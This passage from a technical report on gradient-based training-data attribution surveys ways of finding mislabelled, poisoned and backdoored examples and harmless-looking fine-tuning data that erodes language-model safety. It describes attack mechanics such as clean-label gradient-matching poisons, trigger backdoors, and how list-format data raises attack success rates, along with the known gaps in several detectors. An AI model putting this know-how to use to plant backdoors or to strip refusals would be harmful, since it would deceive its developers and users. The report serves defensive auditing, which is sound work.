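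This problem is worse for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed those sentences, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if that entity was fairly rare. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model lost 261 facts and gained 158, partly because some of the removed names no longer competed as wrong answers to other questions. The low recovery rate for facts, which was 26% at best on Wikipedia, may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of removing a fact as to the influence scores.

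The sentences the scores selected were rarely irrelevant. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned just one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. But about 22% of the selected sentences had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."), which looks more like a fault of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

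### Whether related sentences have a real effect

For grammar too, the test counts related sentences as misses, even if they helped the model learn the construction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such sentences matter by removing them. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pair of test sentences, let m be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Their query was the loss

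−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This loss falls as the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grows. They ranked the training sentences by EK-FAC influence on this loss and used hand-written rules to set aside those that contained the phenomenon. They treated the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, as the indirect evidence. They then retrained the model without these sentences and compared it with a model retrained without 60,000 other sentences of similar length and word frequency.

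The experiment used 270 models trained with different groups of sentences removed. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing the matched sentences did, for every phenomenon and from all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest had less effect. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

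The indirect evidence resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Its wording, measured by BM25, was only 15% to 33% more similar to the test sentences than that of the matched sentences. But in the 11 phenomena that allowed a comparison, it met the structural conditions in the filtering rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched sentences. One phenomenon requires a reflexive to agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence for this phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and the subject but no relative clause.

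Sentences with the phenomenon made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, although they were more common there than in the corpus. An auditor who judges a ranking only by how many obvious examples it contains could therefore reject a useful ranking. But these results are weaker evidence about grammar in general, because the new test pairs came from the same templates as the queries. The drops were also largest for phenomena the models had barely learned. Some of the removed sentences may have supported particular template phrases rather than the grammatical rule.

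The experiment does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because grammar is a matter of form. It shows that gradients can identify abstract structure as well as the layout of an answer, and that the sentences they select can affect what a model learns.

### Procedures in pretraining data

The best evidence that influence depends on more than wording comes from reasoning questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions on arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

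A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence slope questions with different numbers too, but there was little such overlap among most factual questions. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The answers to these questions were usually absent. The table gives the share of questions whose answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

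| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model's figure for facts is lower because its questions were more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened. They searched part of the collection and found answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions among documents that had not ranked highly, so missing documents do not fully explain the zeros and near-zeros for reasoning. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may have missed influential documents.

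Shared format could instead explain the correlation, since all slope questions look alike. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. They concede that the formatting of the reasoning steps accounted for some of the correlation. Surface form matters in pretraining data too, since Grosse and colleagues found that reversing the order of phrases in a text could remove almost all of its influence.

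These results are compatible with the near-zero cosines that Kim and colleagues found. Ruis and colleagues corrected for curvature when tracing long worked solutions to pretraining documents, while Kim and colleagues compared the uncorrected gradients of fine-tuning examples with very short answers. Evidence from one setting should not be used to interpret scores in the other.

### Separating content from format in an audit

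A high score suggests that a small training step on the example would make the queried answer more likely, but it does not show which feature of the example would do so. The query's loss usually covers the whole answer, including words and symbols that only set its layout, so an auditor has to design the query to exclude them.

One way to separate content from format is to score each training example against two queries that differ only in the property of interest, then subtract one score from the other. Suppose each gradient has two entries, the first for format and the second for content, and a harmful answer and a harmless one in the same format have gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1). A training example that shares only the format, with gradient (1, 0), has a dot product of 5 with both, so its difference is 0. An example that shares only the harmful content, with gradient (0, 1), has dot products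 of 1 and −1, so its difference is 2. Ranking by the harmful answer alone would put the example that shares only the format first, with a score of 5 against 1.

Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of subtraction for the results in the table above. It was much better than ranking by the correct sentence alone for reflexives and for words such as "anymore", but made little difference for the other constructions or for facts. To use it on a harmful answer, an auditor would need a harmless answer to the same prompt with a similar length and layout. Concept Influence also makes the query more specific, by replacing its loss with a measure of a chosen concept inside the model.

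An auditor can also write the query in several formats and see whether the same examples stay near the top. If the top examples change completely when the query is rewritten from a numbered list to a paragraph, the ranking probably reflects format. The retraining test should also control for format. If the highest-ranked examples are mostly numbered lists, the comparison group should be randomly chosen numbered lists, because removing any large set of lists might change how the model answers.

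A keyword search is worth running alongside the gradients because it takes little computation, but disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven models and five fine-tuning tasks, and found almost no correlation between rankings from gradients and rankings from text embeddings. It also tested whether one method's scores for two examples could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. When only one of the methods used gradients, the predictions were right at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

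Schoenegger and Roth then read some of the examples that each method treated as similar. BM25 often matched instructions that recurred throughout a dataset. Gradients and embeddings tended to group examples by structure or type of response, even when they shared few keywords. Some of these groups contained both safety-related examples and statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, although their topics are unrelated. An auditor searching for unsafe data could get both from the same query and would have to read the examples to tell them apart.

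## Finding mislabelled and poisoned examples by their gradients

An auditor with no known model behaviour to trace can only compare the training examples with one another. Mislabelled and poisoned examples often have gradients that are unusually large or point in unusual directions. Some correct and valuable examples do too, and the difference between them and the bad examples can be obvious at only some stages of training.

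### Self-influence and wrong labels

Self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, needs no query. The first-order form measures only the length of the gradient. The influence-function version also corrects for curvature:

self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

This estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were missing from the training data. The rise is large when the model can't learn the same thing from other examples. In the four-point fit from the earlier sections, removing the point 10 moves θ from 4 to 2 and raises the loss on 10 from 18 to 32. Removing the point 3 raises the loss on 3 by only 0.39, because the other points keep θ close to it. If the data contained a second 10, removing one of the two would raise the loss on 10 by 6.5 instead of 14.

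Other training examples usually don't support a wrong label. If one photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the other photographs of dogs push the model towards "dog", and little besides the mislabelled example's own gradient pushes it towards "cat". According to George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, a high self-influence suggests that the prediction on an example depends on that example alone, and a low one suggests that other examples have similar inputs and labels.

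In a two-class classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is 1 for the stated class and 0 for the other. If the model gives the true class a probability of 95%, a correct label produces the gradient (−0.05, 0.05) and a wrong one produces (0.95, −0.95), which is 19 times as long. First-order self-influence uses the squared length, so the wrong label would score 361 times as high if everything else were equal.

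This contrast depends on the stage of training. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 50%, so correct and wrong labels produce gradients of the same length. If the model later memorises the wrong label and gives it a probability of 95%, the gradient shrinks to the length of a correct example's. George and colleagues describe models learning the main pattern in the data early in training and fitting the mislabelled examples later. Gradient length is therefore most useful for finding wrong labels when the model is partly trained, which is one reason to add up scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn does.

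An auditor with a trusted test set can also trace the model's mistakes back to training examples. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines after relabelling a random 20% of the nines as fours. For each training image, they averaged its estimated influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. A cut-off on this average caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.40% of the correct ones. About 1,190 of the 11,791 training images had wrong labels, so a reviewer would receive roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms.

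The same approach did much worse on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative and trained a network with 11 million parameters. Mislabelled images still tended to have more harmful influence, but so did many correctly labelled ones. Of the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray, three had wrong labels and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts. They suggest that the model may not have learned the images well enough, or that their curvature estimate was too crude because it covered only the last layer, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

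### Rare but correct examples

The unusual X-rays illustrate the main weakness of self-influence, which is that it can't distinguish errors from rare but correct examples. In the four-point fit, the point 10 might be a mistyped 1 or the only measurement of something real, and its gradient would be the same either way. George and colleagues explain that where examples are sparse, the data alone may not be enough to tell which it is. They also point out that an unlikely label isn't necessarily wrong. If 99% of cases with a given input belong to one class and 1% to another, a correctly recorded case from the smaller class will look like an error. They count a label as wrong when its true probability is below a chosen threshold, but concede that this definition works poorly when the under-represented cases are the ones that matter.

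George and colleagues tested ten detectors of mislabelled examples on 19 text and tabular datasets. The detectors included self-influence, TracIn and AGRA, which compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch. Correcting the labels of the 10% of examples that a detector rated most suspect usually improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%. AGRA was the most consistent, but the detectors' results overlapped too much to show a clear best. The tests used linear models and decision trees, so they are only indirect evidence about large neural networks.

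The detectors usually removed a larger share of the smallest class than of the others. Removing the same share of each class did not reliably improve the final model. Detectors that ranked wrong labels more accurately led to only slightly better models, presumably because losing a rare correct example can do more damage than losing a common one. An auditor who deletes everything above a cut-off may therefore remove the model's only examples of an unusual case. Sending the flagged examples to a reviewer avoids this.

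The cut-off is also hard to choose. When George and colleagues chose it using validation data with the same kinds of error as the training data, removing nothing usually appeared to be best. Filtering generally helped only when they had a clean validation set. They also found that errors made by imperfect labelling rules were harder to detect than random ones, and that a detector's success with random errors did not predict its success with rule-based ones. The result on handwritten digits came from randomly chosen errors, so an auditor would probably do worse with systematic ones.

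### The size and direction of poison gradients

Poisoned examples resemble mislabelled ones when they teach the model something that conflicts with the rest of the data. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples during training on small pictures of clothes. In one experiment, they superimposed coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The average gradient of these poisons was larger than that of the clean examples, and the cosine between the two averages was negative. When they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, the difference in relative size was even greater, because the clean gradients had become small. Making the superimposed coat stronger brought the cosine closer to −1.

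Backdoor poisons behaved differently. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images, labelled them all "coat" and retrained the network for 20 epochs. At first the poisons' average gradient was much larger than that of the clean images. The difference then shrank, and by the end both the ratio of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine between them had moved towards zero. The network had learned to associate the square with coats, which hardly interfered with anything else it had learned. An auditor who computed gradients only at the end of training could therefore miss a successful backdoor.

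These comparisons show that the two groups differ on average, but a detector has to tell individual examples apart. Hong and colleagues knew which images were poisoned and averaged each group's gradients over an epoch. Gradients that point in different directions cancel when averaged, so the clean average can be short even when many clean gradients are long. The individual gradients of poisoned and clean examples could still overlap heavily.

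Hong and colleagues advise against relying on finding and removing poisons, since an attack can work with examples that closely resemble clean ones. They propose limiting the effect of every example instead. They tested a training method from privacy research that shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise. With randomly flipped labels equal to 40% of the clean data, shortening the gradients reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. It did not help against a stronger attack designed to damage accuracy as much as possible. Limiting gradient length also limits what a model can learn from rare correct examples, so this method too fails to separate rare data from bad data.

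### Poisons designed to resemble clean data

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct but alters a few training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model later misclassifies one particular image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes the principle behind an effective attack. If the combined gradient of the altered images points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong answer for the target image, then ordinary training on the altered images also teaches that wrong answer. The target image never has to appear in the training data. Geiping and colleagues compromised an image classifier trained on ImageNet by changing 0.1% of its training images.

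This principle weakens two of the signals described so far. The poisons are correctly labelled, so a reviewer checking the labels will find no error. Only the poisons' combined gradient has to match the target, so no single poison needs an especially large gradient or an exact match.

But the poisons may still become unusual once training starts. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched sets of 500 poisoned images for the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to work. They call the images in this subset the effective poisons, and the attack fails without them. Only about 8% of the poisons were effective when they trained the whole network from scratch, compared with about 90% when they retrained only the last layer of an existing network.

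Effective poisons tend to become isolated after the first few epochs. Each starts as a different image, with a gradient similar to those of other images in its class. As training proceeds, its gradient moves away from those of its class and towards the target's. Because the starting images differ, the poisons' gradients follow different paths and are similar neither to those of their own class nor to one another. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups but do little harm.

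Yang and colleagues built a defence called EPIC on this observation. It trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs, then searches each class at regular intervals for examples with isolated gradients. It picks representative examples, called medoids, so that the gradients in the class are as close as possible to their nearest medoid, then drops any medoid that represents only itself. For example, if the gradients in a class were the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and EPIC picked two medoids, it would pick 1.1, which represents three examples, and 5.0, which represents only itself, so EPIC would drop it. To save computation, EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer instead of the full gradient.

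The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. The first two rows are for networks trained from scratch, and the last two are for networks in which only the last layer was retrained. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack, and the other attacks target particular images.

| Attack | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
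| Gradient matching | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |

EPIC stopped most of the attacks, but it lowered accuracy by about five or six percentage points when the whole network was trained from scratch. It also removes clean examples, and the isolated ones are likely to include rare correct examples that look like errors when ranked by self-influence. With a gentler setting, Yang and colleagues kept accuracy at 92.50%, but 2.3% of the gradient-matching attacks succeeded.

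Removing the examples with the highest loss, or those about which the model was least confident, takes less compute but discarded more clean data and left too many effective poisons. Comparing gradients within a class therefore gave information that the loss did not. The poisons' gradients became isolated only during training, so EPIC can protect a training run but cannot clean a dataset beforehand.

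### Filtering fine-tuning data before training

Two later methods try to find poisoned examples in language-model data before fine-tuning. GraCeFul (Wu et al., 2025) groups examples by their gradients. It rewrites each gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies and keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. It then separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones with hierarchical clustering, which builds larger groups out of smaller ones. Like other clustering methods, it needs enough data to form reliable groups, and it can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or make up most of the data.

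*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately instead of grouping them. It computes the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that converts the model's internal vector at each position into a score for every possible token. To save time, it keeps only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along each of 16 perpendicular directions.

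GradSentry measures how evenly the gradient is spread over these directions. Let σ₁ to σ₁₆ be the singular values, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is the normalised entropy of the shares:

H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is 0 when the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 when all 16 directions have equal shares. With four singular values instead of 16, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give an H of 0.68. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have a higher H because each has to preserve the model's normal answer and link the trigger to the attacker's output.

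GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and places the cut-off at the lowest point between the peaks nearest 0 and 1. If the curve does not have two clear peaks, GradSentry uses 0.7. The best cut-off varied between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Pythia-6.9B, so a fixed value would not suit all of them.

The main test used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset with one of four triggers: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, trigger words in several parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a method catches, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only when both are. The table gives the range over the four triggers. The last two columns come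 from a separate test on unpoisoned data, where a perfect filter would keep every example.

| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | Clean data kept by GradSentry | Clean data kept by GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 88.5–89.7% | 93.9–94.6% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
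| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 99.4% | 91.7% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example, and no model fine-tuned on the filtered data showed the backdoor. Its low F1 on WebQA comes from false alarms. With the rare-token trigger, the F1 of 71.5% corresponds to flagging 271 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. Removing clean examples did little harm, since accuracy on WebQA was at most 1.7 percentage points lower than for models fine-tuned without a filter.

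GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the WebQA poisons, yet the backdoor never worked in the resulting models either, so it didn't need to catch every poison in this test. But when WebQA contained no poison, GraCeFul discarded almost half of it, because clustering can find groups in any sufficiently varied dataset. GradSentry discarded 10.6%, about the same share as it wrongly flagged when poison was present. A large number of flagged examples is therefore not evidence of an attack.

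Both methods use gradients computed before the model is fine-tuned on the suspect data, whereas EPIC's isolated gradients appear only once training has begun. GradSentry's recall and F1 were the same to two decimal places whether Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned with LoRA or updated all the parameters, as expected when filtering comes first.

The choice of layer also mattered. Gradients for the last layers worked almost as well as those for the output layer. For a layer in the middle of the network, the automatic cut-off gave an F1 of 18.18%, the same as flagging the entire dataset when 10% is poisoned. The best possible cut-off would have given 95.37%, so the scores separated the poisoned examples but the automatic cut-off was in the wrong place. The gradients of the LoRA matrices were much less useful, reaching an F1 of only 66.6% even with the best cut-off. An auditor who records only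 LoRA gradients during fine-tuning could miss poisoned examples that the output layer's gradients would clearly identify.

### Whether entropy measures poison or answer length

The four attacks in the GradSentry tests differ only in the trigger. Each adds the same suffix to the answer, an invitation to click a malicious link for more information. A simpler explanation for the high entropy could therefore be that the poisoned answers are longer.

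As for any linear layer, the output layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token on which the loss depends:

G = Σ_t (p_t − y_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t holds the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, y_t has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and h_t is the internal vector at that position. An outer product has only one singular value above zero. A sum of T terms therefore has at most T of them, and the entropy is highest when they are all equal:

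H ≤ log T / log 16, for T up to 16

If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a one-token answer has an entropy of 0. The maximum is 0.5 for four tokens, 0.75 for eight and 1 for sixteen. On FreebaseQA, the best cut-off was between 0.755 and 0.758, so an answer of eight tokens or fewer could not exceed it, whatever its content. The suffix adds at least seven tokens, and more if the link takes several, so even a short trivia answer could exceed the cut-off with the suffix attached.

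The entropy depends on more than length, because a term contributes little when the model already predicts its token well, and similar terms share a direction. It is closer to a count of the poorly predicted tokens whose terms point in different directions. A long, unexpected suffix would raise the entropy even without a trigger. This is an inference from the formula, but Zhao and colleagues report no control for answer length that would rule it out.

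Some of their results fit this explanation. Within each dataset, four very different triggers produced almost the same F1, which suggests that the trigger had little effect on the score. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example when Zhao and colleagues tried to disguise them, which they attribute partly to the suffix dominating the gradient. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of short answers depend mostly on format, which makes the explanation more plausible.

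A direct test would add the suffix to prompts that have no trigger. These examples should score lower than the poisoned ones if entropy reflects the link between trigger and output, and about the same if it reflects length. Researchers could also compare poisoned answers with clean ones of equal length, or test backdoors that change an answer without lengthening it. Until someone runs such tests, GradSentry's perfect recall applies to attacks that add a long, unexpected passage to a short answer. It does not extend to insecure code, which has no such suffix, or to poison that works only when mixed with clean data.

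The comparison also leaves out the methods that need the least computation. It includes CUBE, which clusters internal activations. CUBE caught nearly all the poisoned examples but raised far more false alarms than GradSentry, and it took longer because clustering is slow. GradSentry needs only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, but sorting the answers by length or counting their most common endings takes almost no computation. In a dataset where 500 of 5,000 answers end with the same invitation to click a link, counting endings would find the attack without any gradients.

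### Tracing an observed attack to its examples

Once someone has seen a backdoor work, the auditor can compute the gradient for the triggered prompt and the model's bad answer, and use it as the query for ordinary attribution. Poisons made by gradient matching should score highly when their target is the query, because they were made to resemble its gradient.

The remaining difficulty is that poison gradients can shrink as the model learns the backdoor, as Hong and colleagues observed. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1, a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's, and a difficult clean example's gradient has length 5 and a cosine of 0.05. The dot products are 0.09 for the poisoned example and 0.25 for the clean one, so the clean example ranks first. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh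 and Lowd, 2022) addresses this with renormalised influence, which divides each gradient by its length before taking the dot product. The scores here become 0.9 and 0.05. For TracIn, this means adding up cosines over the checkpoints, much as LESS does.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how well several attribution methods find poisoned examples. They took 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, added a trigger to 100 of the zeros and relabelled these as ones. They used 100 triggered test images as queries and compared the average influence of the poisoned images with that of the clean images in each class. They averaged the scores over 20 models trained with different random starting points and data orders. They also ran the test on handwritten As and Bs from CoMNIST.

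On MNIST, every method gave the poisoned images the most influence. On the letters, only TracIn and gradient cosine did, while influence functions and the plain dot product failed. Gradient cosine and the dot product used the same final models and differed only in whether they divided by gradient length, so this result supports renormalisation. The experiment is small, though, and compares group averages, so a method could pass while still ranking many clean images above poisoned ones.

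Averaging over models was important because the scores from a single model were unreliable. When two networks were trained on the same clean MNIST images from different starting points, the correlation between their influence scores was 0.78 for TracIn and 0.02 for influence functions. Averaging over 20 models raised the correlation between two sets of TracIn scores to 0.94, but the correlation for influence functions stayed close to zero. K and Søgaard conclude that an auditor should estimate an example's expected influence over many possible training runs. This is feasible for small models or LoRA fine-tuning, but takes too much compute for pretraining. Expected influence also describes an average training run rather than the one that produced the model under audit.

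### False alarms in large datasets

Most of these tests poison a fixed share of the data, often 10%. But Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack stays nearly the same as the dataset grows, so the poisons can be a shrinking share of the data.

This makes the false-alarm rate far more important. Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned examples, and a detector catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.06% of the clean data, which was GradSentry's lowest false-alarm rate on unpoisoned data.

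| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples | False alarms | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| 1 million | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| 100 million | 100 | 60,000 | 0.2% |

If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data, the last column would have the same value in every row. At GradSentry's false-positive rate on WebQA, a million clean examples would produce about 106,000 false alarms.

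How much false positives matter depends on what happens to the flagged examples. A developer who deletes them all loses 60,000 examples out of 100 million, which would rarely matter unless they included most of the data on some unusual subject. A reviewer who wants to confirm an attack would have to read about 600 flagged examples for each one that is actually poisoned.

Automatic cut-offs are also likely to become less reliable when poisons are rarer. GradSentry looks for a second peak in the distribution of scores, and 100 poisons among a million examples would barely change that distribution. It would then fall back on a fixed cut-off of 0.7, although the best cut-off on WebQA was above 0.81. Zhao and colleagues tested poison rates down to 1%, which would be 10,000 poisons in a million examples.

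## Harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens safety

A language model that refuses harmful requests may begin to answer them after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, even when nobody has poisoned the data. These examples contain no trigger, wrong label or harmful text, so a reviewer reading them will find nothing to remove. An auditor needs another way to identify the examples that would weaken safety, preferably before anyone trains on them.

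### Finding the worst 100 examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety in Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets, after filtering out openly harmful entries. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered none of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning, giving it an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model answers) of 0%.

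Their query used ten requests about illegal activities, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. Let g_harm be the average gradient for the harmful answers and g_safe the average for the safe ones. The score of a candidate example z is

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

He et al. scaled the gradients to equal length, because short answers otherwise ranked too high. They computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They computed all the gradients on the model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, and the table gives the resulting attack success rates.

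| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 highest, without subtracting g_safe | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 lowest, without subtracting g_safe | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| 100 most similar in hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The 100 harmless Alpaca examples with the highest scores weakened safety as much as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8%. The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from its other method, which compares hidden states, the model's internal activations. That method was less reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its highest-ranked examples gave a rate of 18.3% and its lowest-ranked gave 47.3%, when the highest-ranked should have given the higher rate. With gradient scores, the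 rates were 53.4% and 19.4%.

Similarity to harmful answers was not enough to rank the examples correctly. On Dolly, the least similar examples did about ten times as much damage as the most similar ones. Subtracting g_safe removes what a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request have in common, such as their topic.

Many of the selected examples had a recognisable format. With the queries about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 in Alpaca asked for a list. With queries about hate speech, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions. To test the effect of format, He et al. rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that training on such answers shifts the model's first words away from an apology and towards the first step of a list. Kim et al.'s finding that gradients follow format is less of a problem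 here, because the format itself contributes to the loss of safety.

An auditor would remove the worst examples, though, whereas this experiment trained only on them. The experiment shows that the gradients identified damaging examples before fine-tuning, but not how much safer a model would be if it trained on the rest of the dataset.

### Later tests of the ranking

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested the whole ranking instead of only its ends. From each of two datasets, they took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and fine-tuned three models on each group separately. With He and colleagues' gradient score, the attack success rate fell steadily down the ranking in only one of the six model-dataset combinations. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the rates were 3%, 29%, 39%, 22% and 16%, so removing the highest-ranked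 group would have removed the safest one.

Their own score, SQSD, replaces the two average gradients with directions measured by actual training. They fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The resulting parameter changes give a danger direction and a safety direction. For each of the model's weight matrices, they take the cosine between an example's training step and the danger direction, then subtract the cosine with the safety direction. The example's score is the sum of these differences. The rates fell steadily in 10 of 12 settings.

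SQSD depends heavily on the parameter settings at which the gradients are computed. Wang and colleagues chose settings where small changes had a large effect on the model's safety. When they used less sensitive settings for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the attack success rate for the highest-ranked group fell from 71% to 38%. The less sensitive settings therefore still gave some signal, but an auditor had to prepare the model to get the best ranking.

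A reward model, which rates the safety of a text directly, also found the extremes without using gradients. The average difference between its first and last groups was 44 percentage points, compared with 50 for SQSD. Its ranking was less consistent for the groups in between, with a steady fall in only one of the six combinations.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested removing dangerous examples instead of selecting them. They took 10,000 Alpaca examples, removed the 20% that each method ranked as most dangerous, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 61.75% without filtering, 52% with He and colleagues' gradient score, and 32.5% with DataShield, which uses internal activations. The original model's rate was 11%, so even the best filter left much of the increase. The researchers did not test removing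 a random 20%, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on less data.

A simpler query may be enough when the data includes openly harmful examples. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores the model gives to two possible first words of its response to a harmful request. It subtracts the score for "Sure" from the score for "I", which usually begins a refusal. The gradient of this difference, computed on the original model, shows whether a step on a training example would make refusal less likely. One harmful request is enough. GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and filters only if the resulting model fails a safety test. Hu and colleagues report attack success rates below 6%, but they mixed openly harmful examples into the training data, so the result is weak evidence about data that looks harmless throughout.

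An auditor could also filter the data without choosing a query. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the examples whose gradient norms are closest to the median. It drops examples with large gradients, which appeared to reverse safety training, and those with small gradients, which teach the model little. The filter needs no examples of safe or harmful behaviour, but it works during fine-tuning rather than beforehand.

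### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues adapt gradient search to datasets of about a million examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores each layer's compressed gradient as two vectors, u and v, as LoRIF does. The similarity of two examples is

Σ (u · u′)(v · v′), summed over the layers used

This equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients. SimpleLoRIF leaves out LoRIF's curvature correction on the grounds that a filter needs only a ranking. That argument is weak because the correction can change the ranking, so the results have to justify leaving it out. In the earlier example with two parameters, the correction reversed the order of the two training examples.

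SimpleLoRIF also uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model. The backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop after those four blocks. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks using a maths test unrelated to safety, which measured how well gradient similarity to the training data predicted which new problems a model would learn to solve. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little.

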